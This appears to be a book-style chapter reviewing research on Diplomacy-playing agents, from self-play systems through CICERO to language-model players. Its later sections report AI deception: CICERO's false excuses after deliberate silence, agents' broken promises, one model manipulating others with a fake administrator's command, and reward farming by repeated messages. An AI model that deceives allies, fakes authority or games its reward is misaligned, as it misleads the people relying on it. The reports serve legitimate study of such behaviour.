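An agent that practises with a fixed imitation of a person, as in Overcooked, can learn to exploit the imitation's mistakes. Human-regularized self-play instead has the agent practise with copies of itself and penalizes every copy for departing from human play. Researchers at Meta developed a form of it for the board game Diplomacy, where players need help from rivals they are also trying to beat.

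### Seven players who cannot talk

In Diplomacy, seven players each control one power, such as France or Turkey, on a map of early twentieth-century Europe with 75 provinces. Thirty-four provinces contain a supply centre, and a player who controls 18 centres wins. Each player starts with three or four centres and one army or fleet for each centre. Once a year, a power gains any centre that its units occupy and then adds or removes units to match its number of centres.

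On each turn, all players write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighbouring one or support another unit, and a fleet can carry an army across water. There are no dice and all units are equally strong, so a unit needs support to force its way past another.

*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles et al., 2020) gives an example of how orders interact. France orders its army in Paris to move to Burgundy, which is empty, and Germany orders its army in Munich to move there too. The armies are equally strong, so neither gets in. If France's army in Marseille supports the move from Paris, France has two units against one and takes Burgundy. But Italy can cancel that support by attacking Marseille from Piedmont.

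A unit can also support another player's unit. Suppose an English fleet holds Belgium, and France and Germany each have an army next to it. Neither army can take Belgium alone, but either can with the other's support. If both players order a move, or both order support, the attack fails. The support order must also specify the exact move the other player makes. France and Germany must coordinate like two drivers choosing sides on an unmarked road, except that each would rather take Belgium itself.

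In the original game, players negotiate in private before each turn, but in the no-press version they cannot send messages and have to signal through their orders. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu et al., 2019) explains that a player can propose an alliance by supporting another player's unit, or a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland. The paper's collection of human games shows that cooperation is harder without messages. In games with private messages, 23.6 percent of the supports that players gave each other were decisive, meaning that the attack or defence would otherwise have failed, compared with 7.7 percent in no-press games.

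Many games end in a draw. In the experiments below, a player's score in a draw is usually the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of all players' squares. A player with 10 centres, facing three survivors with 8 each, gets 100/292, or 34 percent. The seven scores add to 100 percent, so equally good players average 14.3 percent.

This makes the game zero-sum, but the guarantee from two-player games does not hold with seven players. One opponent's mistake may help another opponent instead of the agent, and several opponents can attack the agent together.

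### Learning from scratch

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2021) introduced DORA, the first agent to learn the seven-player game without human data. DORA trains two neural networks through self-play: a value network that estimates each player's final score from a position, and a proposal network that suggests likely sets of orders. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets, so DORA considers only about 50 suggestions for each player. It estimates the results of different combinations and calculates an approximate equilibrium for that one turn. The proposal network then learns to suggest the equilibrium orders, and the value network learns to predict the scores that follow from them. DORA also tries changing the orders of a few neighbouring units at a time to find moves that the proposal network would have missed.

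The researchers first tested the method on a two-player version, France against Austria. Five leading players from the site webDiplomacy, including the one ranked first, played 26 games against DORA. DORA averaged 87 percent of the points, or 78 percent after a correction for luck in its random choices between moves. It therefore became superhuman without any human data, which fits the theory of two-player zero-sum games. A program trained only to beat DORA won about 90 percent of their games, so DORA had not found an exact equilibrium.

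The researchers tested DORA in the seven-player game with two agents that had learned from human games. In each test, one agent played against six copies of another. Paquette and colleagues' DipNet imitates human players. SearchBot, which Gray et al. (2021) introduced in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, uses networks trained on human games to search for an equilibrium on each turn. It ranked in the top 2 percent of human players on a popular Diplomacy site.

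| Single agent | Six other players | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| SearchBot | DipNet | 49.4% |
| DORA | Second run of DORA | 7.5% |
| Second run of DORA | DORA | 3.2% |

A single DORA playing against six SearchBots scored slightly less than an equal share. It did better against the weaker DipNets, but earned less than half of what SearchBot earned against them. SearchBot also did badly when it played among DORAs, so neither agent is simply stronger, and how well a strategy works depends on who else is playing.

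Agents from two separate training runs of DORA also did badly with each other. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that self-play can reach incompatible equilibria. As in Overcooked, though, the agents may also have struggled with positions that never arose in their training, and these scores don't distinguish between the two causes.

### Starting from human play does not stop the drift

Paquette and colleagues took DipNet, which had been trained to imitate human players, and trained it further by self-play for about 20,000 updates. The agent then supported other players slightly more often, but the share of those supports that were decisive fell from 10.2 to 5.3 percent. Its overall skill rating hardly changed, so the rating alone would not have shown that cooperation had become less effective.

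Anthony and colleagues tried to limit this drift by having the original imitation network suggest half of the moves their agents considered during training. The agents soon beat DipNet, which was trained to imitate human players. Further training then kept improving their results against a mixture of agents trained by self-play, but not against DipNet.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested two variants of their method that started from human-trained networks. In the first, both networks then learned from self-play as usual. This agent scored 20.5 percent against six SearchBots after 100,000 updates and 18.6 percent after 300,000. Both scores are higher than DORA's 11.0 percent, so the human starting point helped.

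In the second variant, the original imitation network kept suggesting all the moves in training games. The agent scored 36.3 percent among SearchBots after 50,000 updates, but only 34.3 percent after 100,000 and 28.4 percent after 300,000. It got worse with these human-like players even though its training games used only moves a person might make, possibly because the value network, which chose among those moves, was still learning from self-play. The researchers got their best agent by stopping training early, which limits the drift but also gives up any benefit longer training might bring.

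Later measurements support this account of the drift. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) measured how often each agent's preferred order for a unit matched the human player's. DORA matched 29.1 percent of human orders and the second variant matched 37.8 percent. The researchers call both results poor.

### A penalty for leaving human play

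Jacob and colleagues proposed a method called piKL, which keeps a fixed imitation of human play in every decision. Let τ(a) be the probability that this anchor policy gives to action a, and Q(a) the score that the agent expects from that action, given what the other players are likely to do. The agent chooses the policy π that maximizes

Σ π(a) × Q(a) − λ × Σ π(a) × log(π(a)/τ(a))

The first sum is the expected score, and the second is the KL divergence from the anchor. λ sets the size of the agent's penalty for departing from human play.

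At the best policy, the agent cannot gain by moving a little probability from one action to another. The effect of adding a little probability must therefore be the same for every action. For action a, that effect is Q(a) − λ × log(π(a)/τ(a)) − λ. Setting this equal to a constant and solving for π(a) gives

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The agent starts with the human probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the action's value.

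Suppose people choose the first of two actions nine times in ten, but its expected score is 0 and the second action's is 0.2. When λ is 1, the second action's factor is exp(0.2), or 1.22, which raises its probability from 0.10 to only about 0.12. When λ is 0.1, the factor is exp(2), or 7.4, and the probability becomes 0.45. When λ is 0.01, the factor is about 485 million, and the agent almost always chooses the second action.

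If two actions have the same value, as with an arbitrary convention, the agent chooses between them in the same proportions as people do, whatever λ is. It can still improve on human play by choosing an action that people rarely choose but that has a much higher value.

In a real game, Q(a) depends on the other players, whose policies are changing too. On each turn, piKL takes up to 30 likely actions for every player from the imitation network. It then repeatedly picks an action for each player, calculates how every alternative would have scored against the others' picks, and updates each player's policy using a version of the formula above. Jacob and colleagues prove that in two-player zero-sum games, the average of these policies approaches an approximate equilibrium, with a smaller error when λ is small, but they have no such guarantee for seven players.

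The penalty also affects which convention a group settles on. In the earlier country lane example, people pull right nine times in ten and two drivers score 1 for passing safely. If both agents use the formula with λ at 0.2, the only equilibrium has both pulling right more than 99.9 percent of the time, so they follow the human convention more reliably than people do. If λ is 0.1, there is a second equilibrium in which both nearly always pull left, because matching the other driver is worth more than the penalty. Agents that start without a preference will still end up on the right, since the anchor tips them that way at the first step, but a penalty this weak cannot bring back a pair that has already settled on the left.

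Jacob and colleagues also prove that the divergence from the anchor can't end up larger than the highest possible score divided by λ. An agent that copied the anchor would have no penalty, so departing from it is worthwhile only if the gain in score is at least as large as the penalty. The limit is loose for small λ. With scores between 0 and 1 and λ at 0.1, it is 10, far above the divergence of 2.3 for a driver who always pulls left on the country lane.

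The researchers tested piKL on 226 human games held out of training and in games against six copies of the imitation policy. With λ at 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as well as the imitation policy and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ at 0.001, it scored about 5 percent higher than search without a penalty and predicted human orders better. A mild penalty therefore improved play, at least against programs that imitated people.

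In chess and Go, adding search to an imitation network even improved its predictions of human moves. A network that imitated chess players rated 1900 to 1999 predicted 53.2 percent of their moves on its own and 54.3 percent with search. Human players, especially strong ones, think ahead, so a model that also plans can predict their moves better than one that only imitates. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) used similar penalties in Hanabi, and *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) used them in simulated driving.

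### Expecting human play without copying it

With a single value of λ, a high setting helps the agent model people but makes it play much like them, while a low setting makes it play more strongly but assume that everyone else does too. Bakhtin and colleagues addressed this in no-press Diplomacy in 2022 with DiL-piKL (distributional lambda piKL), which draws a value of λ for each player from a range at each step of planning. The agent therefore plans for opponents who vary in how closely they follow typical human play.

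The agent then chooses its own move with a low λ. During play, the researchers usually drew the modelled players' values from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, while the agent used 0.0001. If people choose one action 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the rarer action must raise the expected score by 22 percentage points to become equally likely with λ at 0.1, but by only about 0.02 percentage points with λ at 0.0001. The agent's own move is therefore close to a best response to the players it expects, and human habits affect it mostly through those expectations. On the first turn, the researchers used higher values for everyone, including 0.01 for the agent, so that it would vary its openings as people do.

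A simpler method would be to train a best response to the clone, as in Overcooked. But a clone sometimes makes terrible moves that the people it imitates would avoid. Suppose that one time in twenty it chooses a move that lowers its expected score by 0.3. Under the piKL formula with λ at 0.1, the probability of that move falls to about 1 in 380. An agent that plans for this adjusted player can't rely so much on blunders. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that the adjustment also improves the agent's judgement of positions that require accurate play, such as a defensive line that holds only if the defender makes no mistakes.

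### From planning to self-play

Bakhtin and colleagues then used DiL-piKL in training an agent called Diplodocus. They first trained policy and value networks on roughly 46,000 human games from webDiplomacy, using only moves by the better half of players. Self-play started from these networks, with an unchanging copy of the policy network as the anchor throughout.

On each turn of a training game, the proposal network suggests actions for all seven players, the value network estimates their results, and DiL-piKL calculates a policy for each player. The program picks a move for each player and continues the game. The proposal network then learns to predict the policies from planning, and the value network learns from the policies' estimated scores. Better networks improve the next round of planning, which produces better training examples. This training loop differs from DORA's in two main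 ways. The networks start from human play, and every planning step penalizes departures from it.

The researchers trained Diplodocus-Low with λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with 0.01 and 0.1. In each version, the proposal network learned from players with both values, so it continued to propose human-like moves alongside stronger ones. Both versions learned from human records, but neither played with people during training.

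Bakhtin and colleagues found that planning with DiL-piKL during play helped much more when the networks had also trained with it in self-play. With networks that had only imitated people, it scored little or no better than search without a penalty.

### Results with other agents

Bakhtin and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 games with players drawn at random from a pool of programs. They then entered four agents in a tournament with people. The table gives average scores with standard errors.

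| Agent | How it trained | With other agents | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with an anchor | 29% ± 1 | 26% ± 4 |
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with an anchor | 28% ± 1 | 27% ± 4 |
| DNVI-NPU | Self-play from a human start, with human-like moves suggested throughout | 20% ± 1 | Not tested |
| BRBot | Best response to a clone | 18% ± 1 | 23% ± 4 |
| DNVI | Self-play from a human start | 15% ± 1 | Not tested |
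| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% ± 1 | 13% ± 3 |

The two Diplodocus agents were clearly ahead of the other programs, scoring 8 or 9 points more than the best agent that had a human starting point but no penalty. However, five of the eight programs in the pool also planned with DiL-piKL, and four of those used networks trained only on human games. Diplodocus had therefore trained with players similar to many of its test opponents, which may have widened its lead.

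The researchers also tracked how well each agent predicted moves in about 630 held-out human games. DNVI started from the same model of human play as Diplodocus, but its predictions worsened as training went on. DORA also moved away from human play during training. Diplodocus-High's predictions stayed accurate while its score against human-like programs rose considerably. This is the most direct evidence that the penalty prevents drift and that starting from human play alone does not.

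However, these curves describe the proposal network, not the moves Diplodocus plays. The network learned partly from modelled players with a high λ, whose moves stay close to the clone's, which explains some of its accuracy. Diplodocus itself plays with a low λ, so its moves may be less typical of people.

### The tournament with people

The tournament had 200 games and 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent, and each of the four agents played 50 games. Everyone was anonymous, and the participants knew that one player was an AI but not which one. The researchers paid them by the hour rather than by results, to discourage collusion. Players had five minutes per turn, and each game ended at a random point unknown in advance. The contractor running the tournament mistakenly ended roughly the first 80 games too early.

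Diplodocus-High averaged 27 percent and Diplodocus-Low 26 percent, nearly twice an equal share. BRBot averaged 23 percent and DORA 13 percent. The researchers also calculated Elo ratings, which account for the strength of a player's opponents and the power the player was assigned. Among the 43 human and AI participants who played at least five games, Diplodocus-High ranked first, Diplodocus-Low third, BRBot sixth and DORA 32nd.

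DORA performed about average when playing with people, as it had with human-like programs. It did much better than Hanabi agents do when people misread their hints. A Hanabi team depends on its signals being understood, but a Diplomacy player can still gain from good tactics when nobody understands its signals.

Diplodocus-High's 4-point lead over BRBot has a standard error of nearly 6 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The tournament therefore cannot show whether human-regularized self-play does better with people than a best response to a clone. If the true difference were 4 points, each agent would need to play around 400 games for the lead to reach twice its standard error. Diplodocus-High's lead over DORA is 14 points, with a standard error of 5, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

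The tournament also does not show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players. The human ranked second averaged 25 percent over 13 games, with a standard error of 6 points. Another human averaged 22 percent over 57 games, with a standard error of 3 points. Bakhtin and colleagues claim only that Diplodocus played at least as well as the experts in this group.

DNVI and DNVI-NPU did not play in the tournament. The three human-trained agents that did play all used human data throughout training, either as an anchor or as a fixed opponent. Starting from human play and then dropping the anchor led to worse results in games among programs, but the tournament did not test how much worse the results would be in games with people.

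### What three experts thought

Bakhtin and colleagues also asked three expert players to review the tournament games. Each expert saw seven games by each agent, one as each power, without knowing which agent was which. All three chose a Diplodocus agent as the strongest, the most human-like and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

The three experts disagreed about whether Diplodocus-Low or Diplodocus-High was better. Two considered Diplodocus-Low the strongest, while the third called it "very weak" and preferred Diplodocus-High on every question. One of those who preferred Diplodocus-Low said Diplodocus-High was the agent they would least like to work with, because it seemed to be "very much in it for itself". The experts reviewed different games, which may explain some of the disagreement. For the review, they also judged the agents from records rather than by playing with them,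 so their answers are weaker evidence about cooperation than ratings from teammates would be.

The experts' comments are more informative about how the other agents failed. One expert thought DORA's support orders were often good but that it misjudged what people were likely to do. In a game as Turkey, it repeatedly seemed to expect Russia not to attack. The expert said it did not allow for vindictiveness, which can lead people to retaliate even when another move would earn them more. DORA had never trained against such players, since its copies were all trying to maximize their own scores.

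The same expert said that BRBot, by contrast, constantly signalled that it wanted to cooperate, but with every other power at once, which is as uninformative as not signalling at all. It would then attack a supposed ally when it had the chance. Another expert said that BRBot sometimes used support orders to invite other players to take its own centres. Such signals may have worked on the clone during training, but people could see that the offers were insincere or made no sense.

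Diplodocus also had trouble responding to individual players. One expert noticed that Diplodocus-High kept proposing an alliance after the other player had refused it. Another found that Diplodocus-Low seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn, sometimes abandoning one before gaining anything from it. The anchor represents what people typically do in a position, but an ally also has to notice what the particular player has been doing.

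### A language model with the same target

Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, trained a language model to play no-press Diplomacy. DipNet played the training games and served as the anchor. piKL estimated the value of different actions, and the language model learned to reproduce the policy that piKL's formula gave, choosing orders one unit at a time. Xu and colleagues proved that these separate choices can represent the same policy as choosing all the orders together.

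Xu and colleagues report that, in games without messages, their model outperformed CICERO, which also plans with a form of piKL, using 1.5 percent as much training data. They estimated that figure from computing use, and it counts games that programs generated for training but excludes records of human play. The method still depends on human play because it uses DipNet, which was trained on Paquette and colleagues' collection of more than 150,000 human games. Xu and colleagues measured their model's strength against other programs, so their results do not show how well it cooperates with people.

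## How CICERO negotiated with people

Diplodocus played Diplomacy without messages. Meta's researchers built CICERO for the full game, in which players negotiate but don't have to keep their promises. CICERO sent and received an average of 292 messages per game. One part of the system learned to choose moves through self-play that was kept close to human play, while another learned to write messages purely by imitating people.

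### One turn, step by step

Bakhtin and colleagues give an example in which CICERO, playing France, is stuck in a fight with England that hurts them both. CICERO proposes ending it so that England can concentrate on Russia and France on Italy, and England replies.

CICERO first predicts what the other players will do. A network trained on human games estimates how likely each set of orders is, given the board and the conversation so far. piKL, the planning method described in the previous section, uses these estimates as its anchor policy and shifts probability towards orders that benefit the player giving them.

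The planning step corrects a weakness of pure imitation. In one position, the imitation network gave England a 94 percent chance of convoying an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, though England had never agreed to this, and the network gave Belgium an 85 percent chance. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) suggests that this happens because people usually send such thanks after a real agreement. Planning avoids the error because it also evaluates whether the orders are good for England.

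Since conversations are private, CICERO plans separately with each of the other six players. If it has agreed with Germany to attack Austria, its prediction for Germany should reflect the agreement, but its prediction for Austria should not. It then combines the six predictions and chooses the orders a that maximize

expected score + λ × log τ(a)

Here τ(a) is the probability of those orders given the conversation, and λ is 0.003. If the conversation makes one set of orders ten times as probable as another, that set gets a bonus of 0.003 × 2.3, or about 0.7 percentage points of the final score. CICERO's earlier messages can therefore decide between orders with similar expected scores, but a larger expected gain outweighs them.

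If England accepts the truce, CICERO, playing France, predicts an 85 percent chance that England's fleet will withdraw. CICERO pulls back its own fleet and starts moving its armies away from the coast. If England answers that it can't trust France, CICERO expects an attack with about 90 percent probability and attacks Edinburgh. If England accepts on condition that France's armies leave Kiel and Holland, CICERO withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies where they are, because moving them would leave it too vulnerable.

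CICERO bases each message on an intent, a set of planned orders for itself and the person it is writing to. Its own part is the orders it currently plans to submit. For the other player, it picks the orders that would help CICERO most from those the player might plausibly give and a person might plausibly discuss at this point. The dialogue model receives the intent along with the board and the conversation. When the intent is for CICERO to enter Bulgaria with the other player's support, the model might write, "Could you support me into BUL in return?"

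Several filters then check the message. Sixteen classifiers, trained to tell human messages from corrupted ones, check for nonsense and contradictions. In the games with people, they rejected 53 percent of the messages they checked. Another filter rejects messages that make CICERO's planned orders seem less likely. When the choice of message could noticeably affect the score, a third filter estimates how the recipient would respond to each of eight candidate messages and removes the three worst. For example, it might remove a message that tells a player where CICERO is about to attack.

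CICERO repeats the planning whenever it sends or receives a message. When time runs out, it submits its most recent orders.

### Labelling human messages with plans

To learn how people put plans into words, the dialogue model needed examples of messages paired with intents. The human records contained only messages and players' final orders, and the two often don't match. Suppose England offers to support a French move into Holland but then attacks France. England may have been lying, or it may have changed its mind after a later message. If the researchers had labelled the offer with England's final orders, the model would have learned to write friendly offers when planning an attack.

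The researchers instead trained a second network to predict players' orders from their conversations, and used its predictions as labels. They first removed the 5 percent of turns that looked most deceptive, using a dialogue model to estimate how likely each turn was to provoke a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn".

To label a message, the researchers gave the network the conversation only up to that point, then added a made-up exchange in which both players wrote, "I've entered those orders." This led the network to predict what the players would do if they had just reached an agreement. On 194 messages the researchers had labelled by hand, the predictions included the right orders 97 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for a basic version of the network.

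During a game, the planner supplies the intent. The dialogue model learned from honest-looking examples, so it tends to describe whatever plan it receives.

### Learning the effects of conversation without simulating any

CICERO's planner also needs to judge how good a position is, which it learned through self-play. Simulating hundreds of messages in every training game would have taken a huge amount of compute, but training players that ignored conversation would have missed the coordination it makes possible.

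Suppose Germany often supports a French move into either Ruhr or Munich, and the two players privately agree on the destination, choosing each equally often. A program that models each player separately learns that France goes to each place half the time and that Germany supports each move half the time. If it draws their orders independently, the orders match only half the time. A program that models both players' orders together learns that they nearly always match, even without access to the messages.

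Bakhtin and colleagues built this idea into a method called CoShar piKL (correlated and shared piKL). It uses a single anchor policy for the combined orders of all seven players:

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Σ Qᵢ(aᵢ)/λ)

Here a is a combination of orders for all players, τ(a) is how likely that combination is in human play, and Qᵢ(aᵢ) is the score player i can expect from their own orders. Combinations in which France goes to Ruhr while Germany supports a move to Munich have a low τ, so they remain rare unless the players have a lot to gain from them.

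With 35 options for each player, there are more than 60 billion combinations, too many to calculate. The researchers therefore used a version that needs less computation, taking one small step towards this policy on each turn of a training game. The anchor stays fixed throughout.

They tested the result in games against six programs that imitated human coordination. An agent that judged positions using this training scored 55 percent, compared with 47 percent for an agent whose training treated each player separately. Against programs that did not coordinate, the first agent scored 22 percent and the second 26 percent. The joint anchor therefore helps when opponents make private agreements, as people do.

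### Why rewards could not change the language

Self-play changed how CICERO valued positions and which moves it considered, but not its dialogue model. Brown and colleagues say they did not attempt reinforcement learning that included conversation. The dialogue model started as a 2.7-billion-parameter language model trained on internet text. It then learned to predict messages from 40,408 human games on the site webDiplomacy, which contained 12.9 million messages.

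CICERO's dialogue model was not trained to repeat messages that helped it win, so its words could not acquire private meanings, as words can when two agents adjust to each other. In the 2017 Facebook experiments, by contrast, training used each agent's score to update the network that wrote its messages.

Rewards could still influence what CICERO talked about, because the planner chose the intent and one of the filters removed messages with poor expected results. Selecting messages this way can make an agent evasive or one-sided. But the messages come from a model of human writing, and the human reader has not been trained alongside CICERO to find hidden meanings in them.

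The researchers trained CICERO's dialogue model and planner only on recorded human games or self-play, not with live human partners. People did play against earlier versions during development, and experts labelled messages from 11 of those games as sensible or not. The researchers used these labels to set the thresholds of the filters that discarded nonsensical messages.

### Ratings with and without a plan

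Bakhtin and colleagues compared three versions of the dialogue model in 126 game situations. The simplest took only the conversation as input, the second added the state of the game, and the third added the intent as well. Two expert players rated the messages before any filtering.

| Information given to the model | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | High quality | Perplexity |
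|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% | 8.02 |
| With the game state | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% | 7.94 |
| With the game state and intent | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% | 7.70 |

Access to the game state accounted for most of the improvement in describing the board, while the intent did more to keep messages consistent with the plan. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts words, fell by only 4 percent even though the share of high-quality messages nearly doubled. As with the 2017 bots, it gave little indication of how useful the messages were.

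The raters were co-authors of the paper and had deliberately picked interesting situations. They knew that a program had written the messages, but not which version of it. The comparison between versions is therefore more reliable than the absolute percentages, which may not reflect how the model performs in ordinary positions.

### Forty games in an online league

CICERO played 40 games against 82 people in a webDiplomacy league between 19 August and 13 October 2022. It averaged 25.8 percent of the points, while its opponents averaged 12.4 percent. It ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who had played more than one game. Among the 19 who had played at least five games, it ranked second, behind a person who averaged 35 percent over 11 games.

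CICERO scored about 1.8 times an equal share of 14.3 percent, a strong result against people. Bakhtin and colleagues emphasize that it scored more than twice its opponents' average, but this ratio is larger partly because the players share a fixed total, so a high score for CICERO automatically lowers that average.

The league allowed only five minutes of negotiation per turn, which suited a program that could conduct six conversations at once. CICERO sometimes contradicted itself or its plans. The researchers suspect that people overlooked this because they were in a hurry and occasionally made similar mistakes. The researchers expect longer negotiations to be harder for CICERO.

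The researchers also did not tell the opponents that one of the players was a program. The site tells users that it takes part in AI research, but players learned about CICERO only after the study ended. Brown and colleagues say they wanted to see whether CICERO could pass as human, and they expected people to treat a known program differently. In an earlier experiment without messages, several players had tried to identify the program so they could attack it.

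No in-game message indicated that anyone had recognized CICERO as a program, although one player voiced a suspicion afterwards. The league therefore shows that people will cooperate with CICERO when they think it is human, but not how they behave when they know it is a program.

### Tactics or persuasion?

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) argue in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* that CICERO won mainly through tactics. They ran 24 games with two to four human players and copies of CICERO in the other seats. The human players had ten minutes per turn and knew they would face a program. CICERO won 20 of the games.

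CICERO's number of wins overstates its dominance, because it held 99 of the 168 seats. If all players had been equally good, it would have won about 14 games. Comparing players who had the same power is more informative. CICERO finished with more supply centres than people did, on average, with every power. As Austria it averaged 7.9 against the humans' 1.0, but as Italy it averaged only 4.1 against 3.9.

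To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people to enter their planned orders before negotiations began, while CICERO's were already in its records. They counted a suggestion as successful if the recipient had not planned the move but then ordered it. People and CICERO made suggestions in about 8 percent of their messages.

| Who made the suggestion | Success with people | Success with CICERO |
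|---|---|---|
| People | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| CICERO | 10.9% | 7.0% |

People were about twice as good as CICERO at persuading other people. They also tried to work out which player was CICERO, and became quite good at it by the end of the game, even if they had never played against it before. Some of the difference may therefore come from people distrusting CICERO once they had identified it, rather than from weaker arguments. In the league, where nobody was looking for a program, CICERO may have been more persuasive.

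Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games among seven copies of CICERO, only three of which could send messages. Depending on the game, those three sent ordinary CICERO messages, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games. They earned 0.2 more supply centres in the best condition than with random messages, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Playing France instead of Russia made a larger difference, 2.8 centres.

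These games suggest that CICERO's messages have little effect on other copies of CICERO. But the table shows that CICERO is also the hardest player to persuade, so the games are weak evidence about the value of talking to people. Comparing its messages with random text also doesn't measure the benefit of reading what others write. When Brown and colleagues tested a version that neither sent messages nor considered those it received, it scored 10.5 percent against six normal copies, well below an equal share.

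The records of the league games offer more direct evidence. Brown and colleagues counted the moves that one player supported for another and that the other player made. CICERO would have taken part in 2.1 of these per game with the orders it had planned before each turn's conversation, and it took part in 2.6 with its final orders. Its human opponents averaged 3.5. Conversation therefore helped CICERO coordinate with people, but CICERO still coordinated less than they did with each other.

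Testing CICERO against programs that imitate people would have given misleading results. Against six of these programs, CICERO scored 32 percent normally and 50 percent when it sent about four times as many messages. In the human records, frequent messages often accompany a friendly relationship, and the imitators had learned to be friendly to anyone who wrote a lot. The same increase in messages made almost no difference against copies of CICERO. Removing the intents, which the experts had found very useful, did not hurt CICERO's score against the imitators.

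The two research teams partly agree on why CICERO is limited. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it considers only how a message will affect the current turn, not how it might build or damage a relationship over the rest of the game. It also cannot plan a question or an explanation, because its intents are only orders. Good human players use conversation to build relationships, ask questions and explain themselves.

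Still, CICERO's tactics and communication are less separate than the criticism implies. CICERO uses conversation to predict what people will do as well as to persuade them, and a player who correctly judges from a message that an attack is coming has benefited from communication without persuading anyone. CICERO's tactical judgement also depends on human data, because it learned to value positions by assuming that players would act much as people do.

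### How honest was it?

Bakhtin and colleagues describe CICERO as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". The design partly supports this, because CICERO bases each message on the orders it plans to give at that moment and does not deliberately describe a false plan. But it can later change the plan without telling the other player, and its filters can block a truthful message that would hurt its position.

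*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop CICERO, on when it went silent. When CICERO planned to betray someone, all its candidate messages were honest about the plan, so the strategic filter rejected them and it sent nothing. It also sometimes stopped replying when an ally rejected its proposal and suggested one that was worse for CICERO.

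On the next turn, CICERO would often apologize and say that it would have changed its orders if it had seen the ally's message in time. Zijlstra thinks it learned this excuse from people, who often write something similar after a silence. Many players accepted the excuse and kept cooperating, which left CICERO better off than if it had kept its ally happy. The excuse worked less well when CICERO repeated it to the same person.

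The excuse was false, because CICERO had processed the message and chosen its orders anyway. It had learned this familiar way of avoiding blame from human conversation. The check against the planned orders could not catch the excuse, which was a claim about the past. Zijlstra does not say how often this happened, but the example shows that linking messages to planned moves only makes statements about those moves more reliable.

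Wongkamjan and colleagues measured broken commitments, in which a player says they will make a move and then doesn't. Their program flagged 0.8 percent of CICERO's messages to people, compared with 1.5 percent of people's messages to each other. Only about half of the flagged messages were real broken commitments, and the program could not detect false excuses or the betrayal of a general alliance. The results are evidence that CICERO kept specific promises fairly well, but not that it was honest in general.

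Players marked 14.4 percent of the messages they received from CICERO as lies, but only 7.1 percent of those from other people. They were poor judges, since they correctly identified only five lies among 2,276 messages from other people. They admitted to lying in about 5 percent of their messages to CICERO and 2 percent of those to each other. The researchers suggest that people lied to CICERO more because they believed it would not hold a grudge.

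### Later agents built on language models

General-purpose language models can now play the full game of Diplomacy without training on recorded games. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) gave such models a written description of the board, a list of legal moves and three rounds of negotiation per turn. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a smaller model. The models' only human data was the general text they were trained on, which may have included writing about Diplomacy. No people played, and the researchers left games against people to future work.

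Larger models generally did better. But when Duffy and colleagues used another language model to compare four models' promises with their next orders, it classified 35 to 51 percent of the promises as broken. Promises to support another player's unit failed most often, at rates of 66 to 76 percent. Some of these failures were probably mistakes, because the models also gave many invalid orders, but a human ally relying on the support would still often not have received it.

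The study also shows why success with other models may not carry over to people. In one experiment, a model playing Turkey had to improve its relationships with six copies of another model, all of which treated it as an enemy. Lying improved a relationship in 11 percent of attempts. Sending a fake administrator's command to obey Turkey, which would be unlikely to fool a person, worked in 31 percent.

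*SPIN-Bench* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o1, otherwise a strong planner, scored much lower in Diplomacy when negotiation was allowed. The models' messages nearly always matched their stated goals, but most models lacked the flexibility of skilled human negotiators and kept to simple patterns of communication after betrayals or changes of alliance.

Human game records may help with negotiating style. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) used webDiplomacy games from the collection used to build CICERO to study tactics such as discussing moves, building rapport and apologizing. People who used these tactics tended to gain more supply centres, though this may be because players in a strong position have more reason to talk. Further training on the human messages made language models' tactics more like those of people. This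 finding comes from comparing messages, so it does not show that people would cooperate more with the retrained models.

By 2026, researchers were also training a model's language on rewards from the game, which CICERO's developers had avoided. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned from full games with messages. It received 1 point for each supply centre it captured and 0.02 points for each message it sent while players were planning moves. The researchers mention no training on human games, and they used no KL penalty to keep the model close to its original language.

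The model began sending the same message repeatedly, which earned extra points. It also began repeating entries in its private diary, although this earned nothing. Its messages increasingly imitated the manner of Napoleon or an emperor and used royal titles. Human readers told to look for this style correctly picked the later of two excerpts 83 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for readers given no hint.

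Hints about corrupted text or the growing use of foreign languages did not help readers, partly because some of the short excerpts contained no examples. The clearest changes were therefore in style and repetition. Because the other players in these games were also programs, the study does not show whether people would trust an ally who wrote this way.

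## How much human data an agent needs

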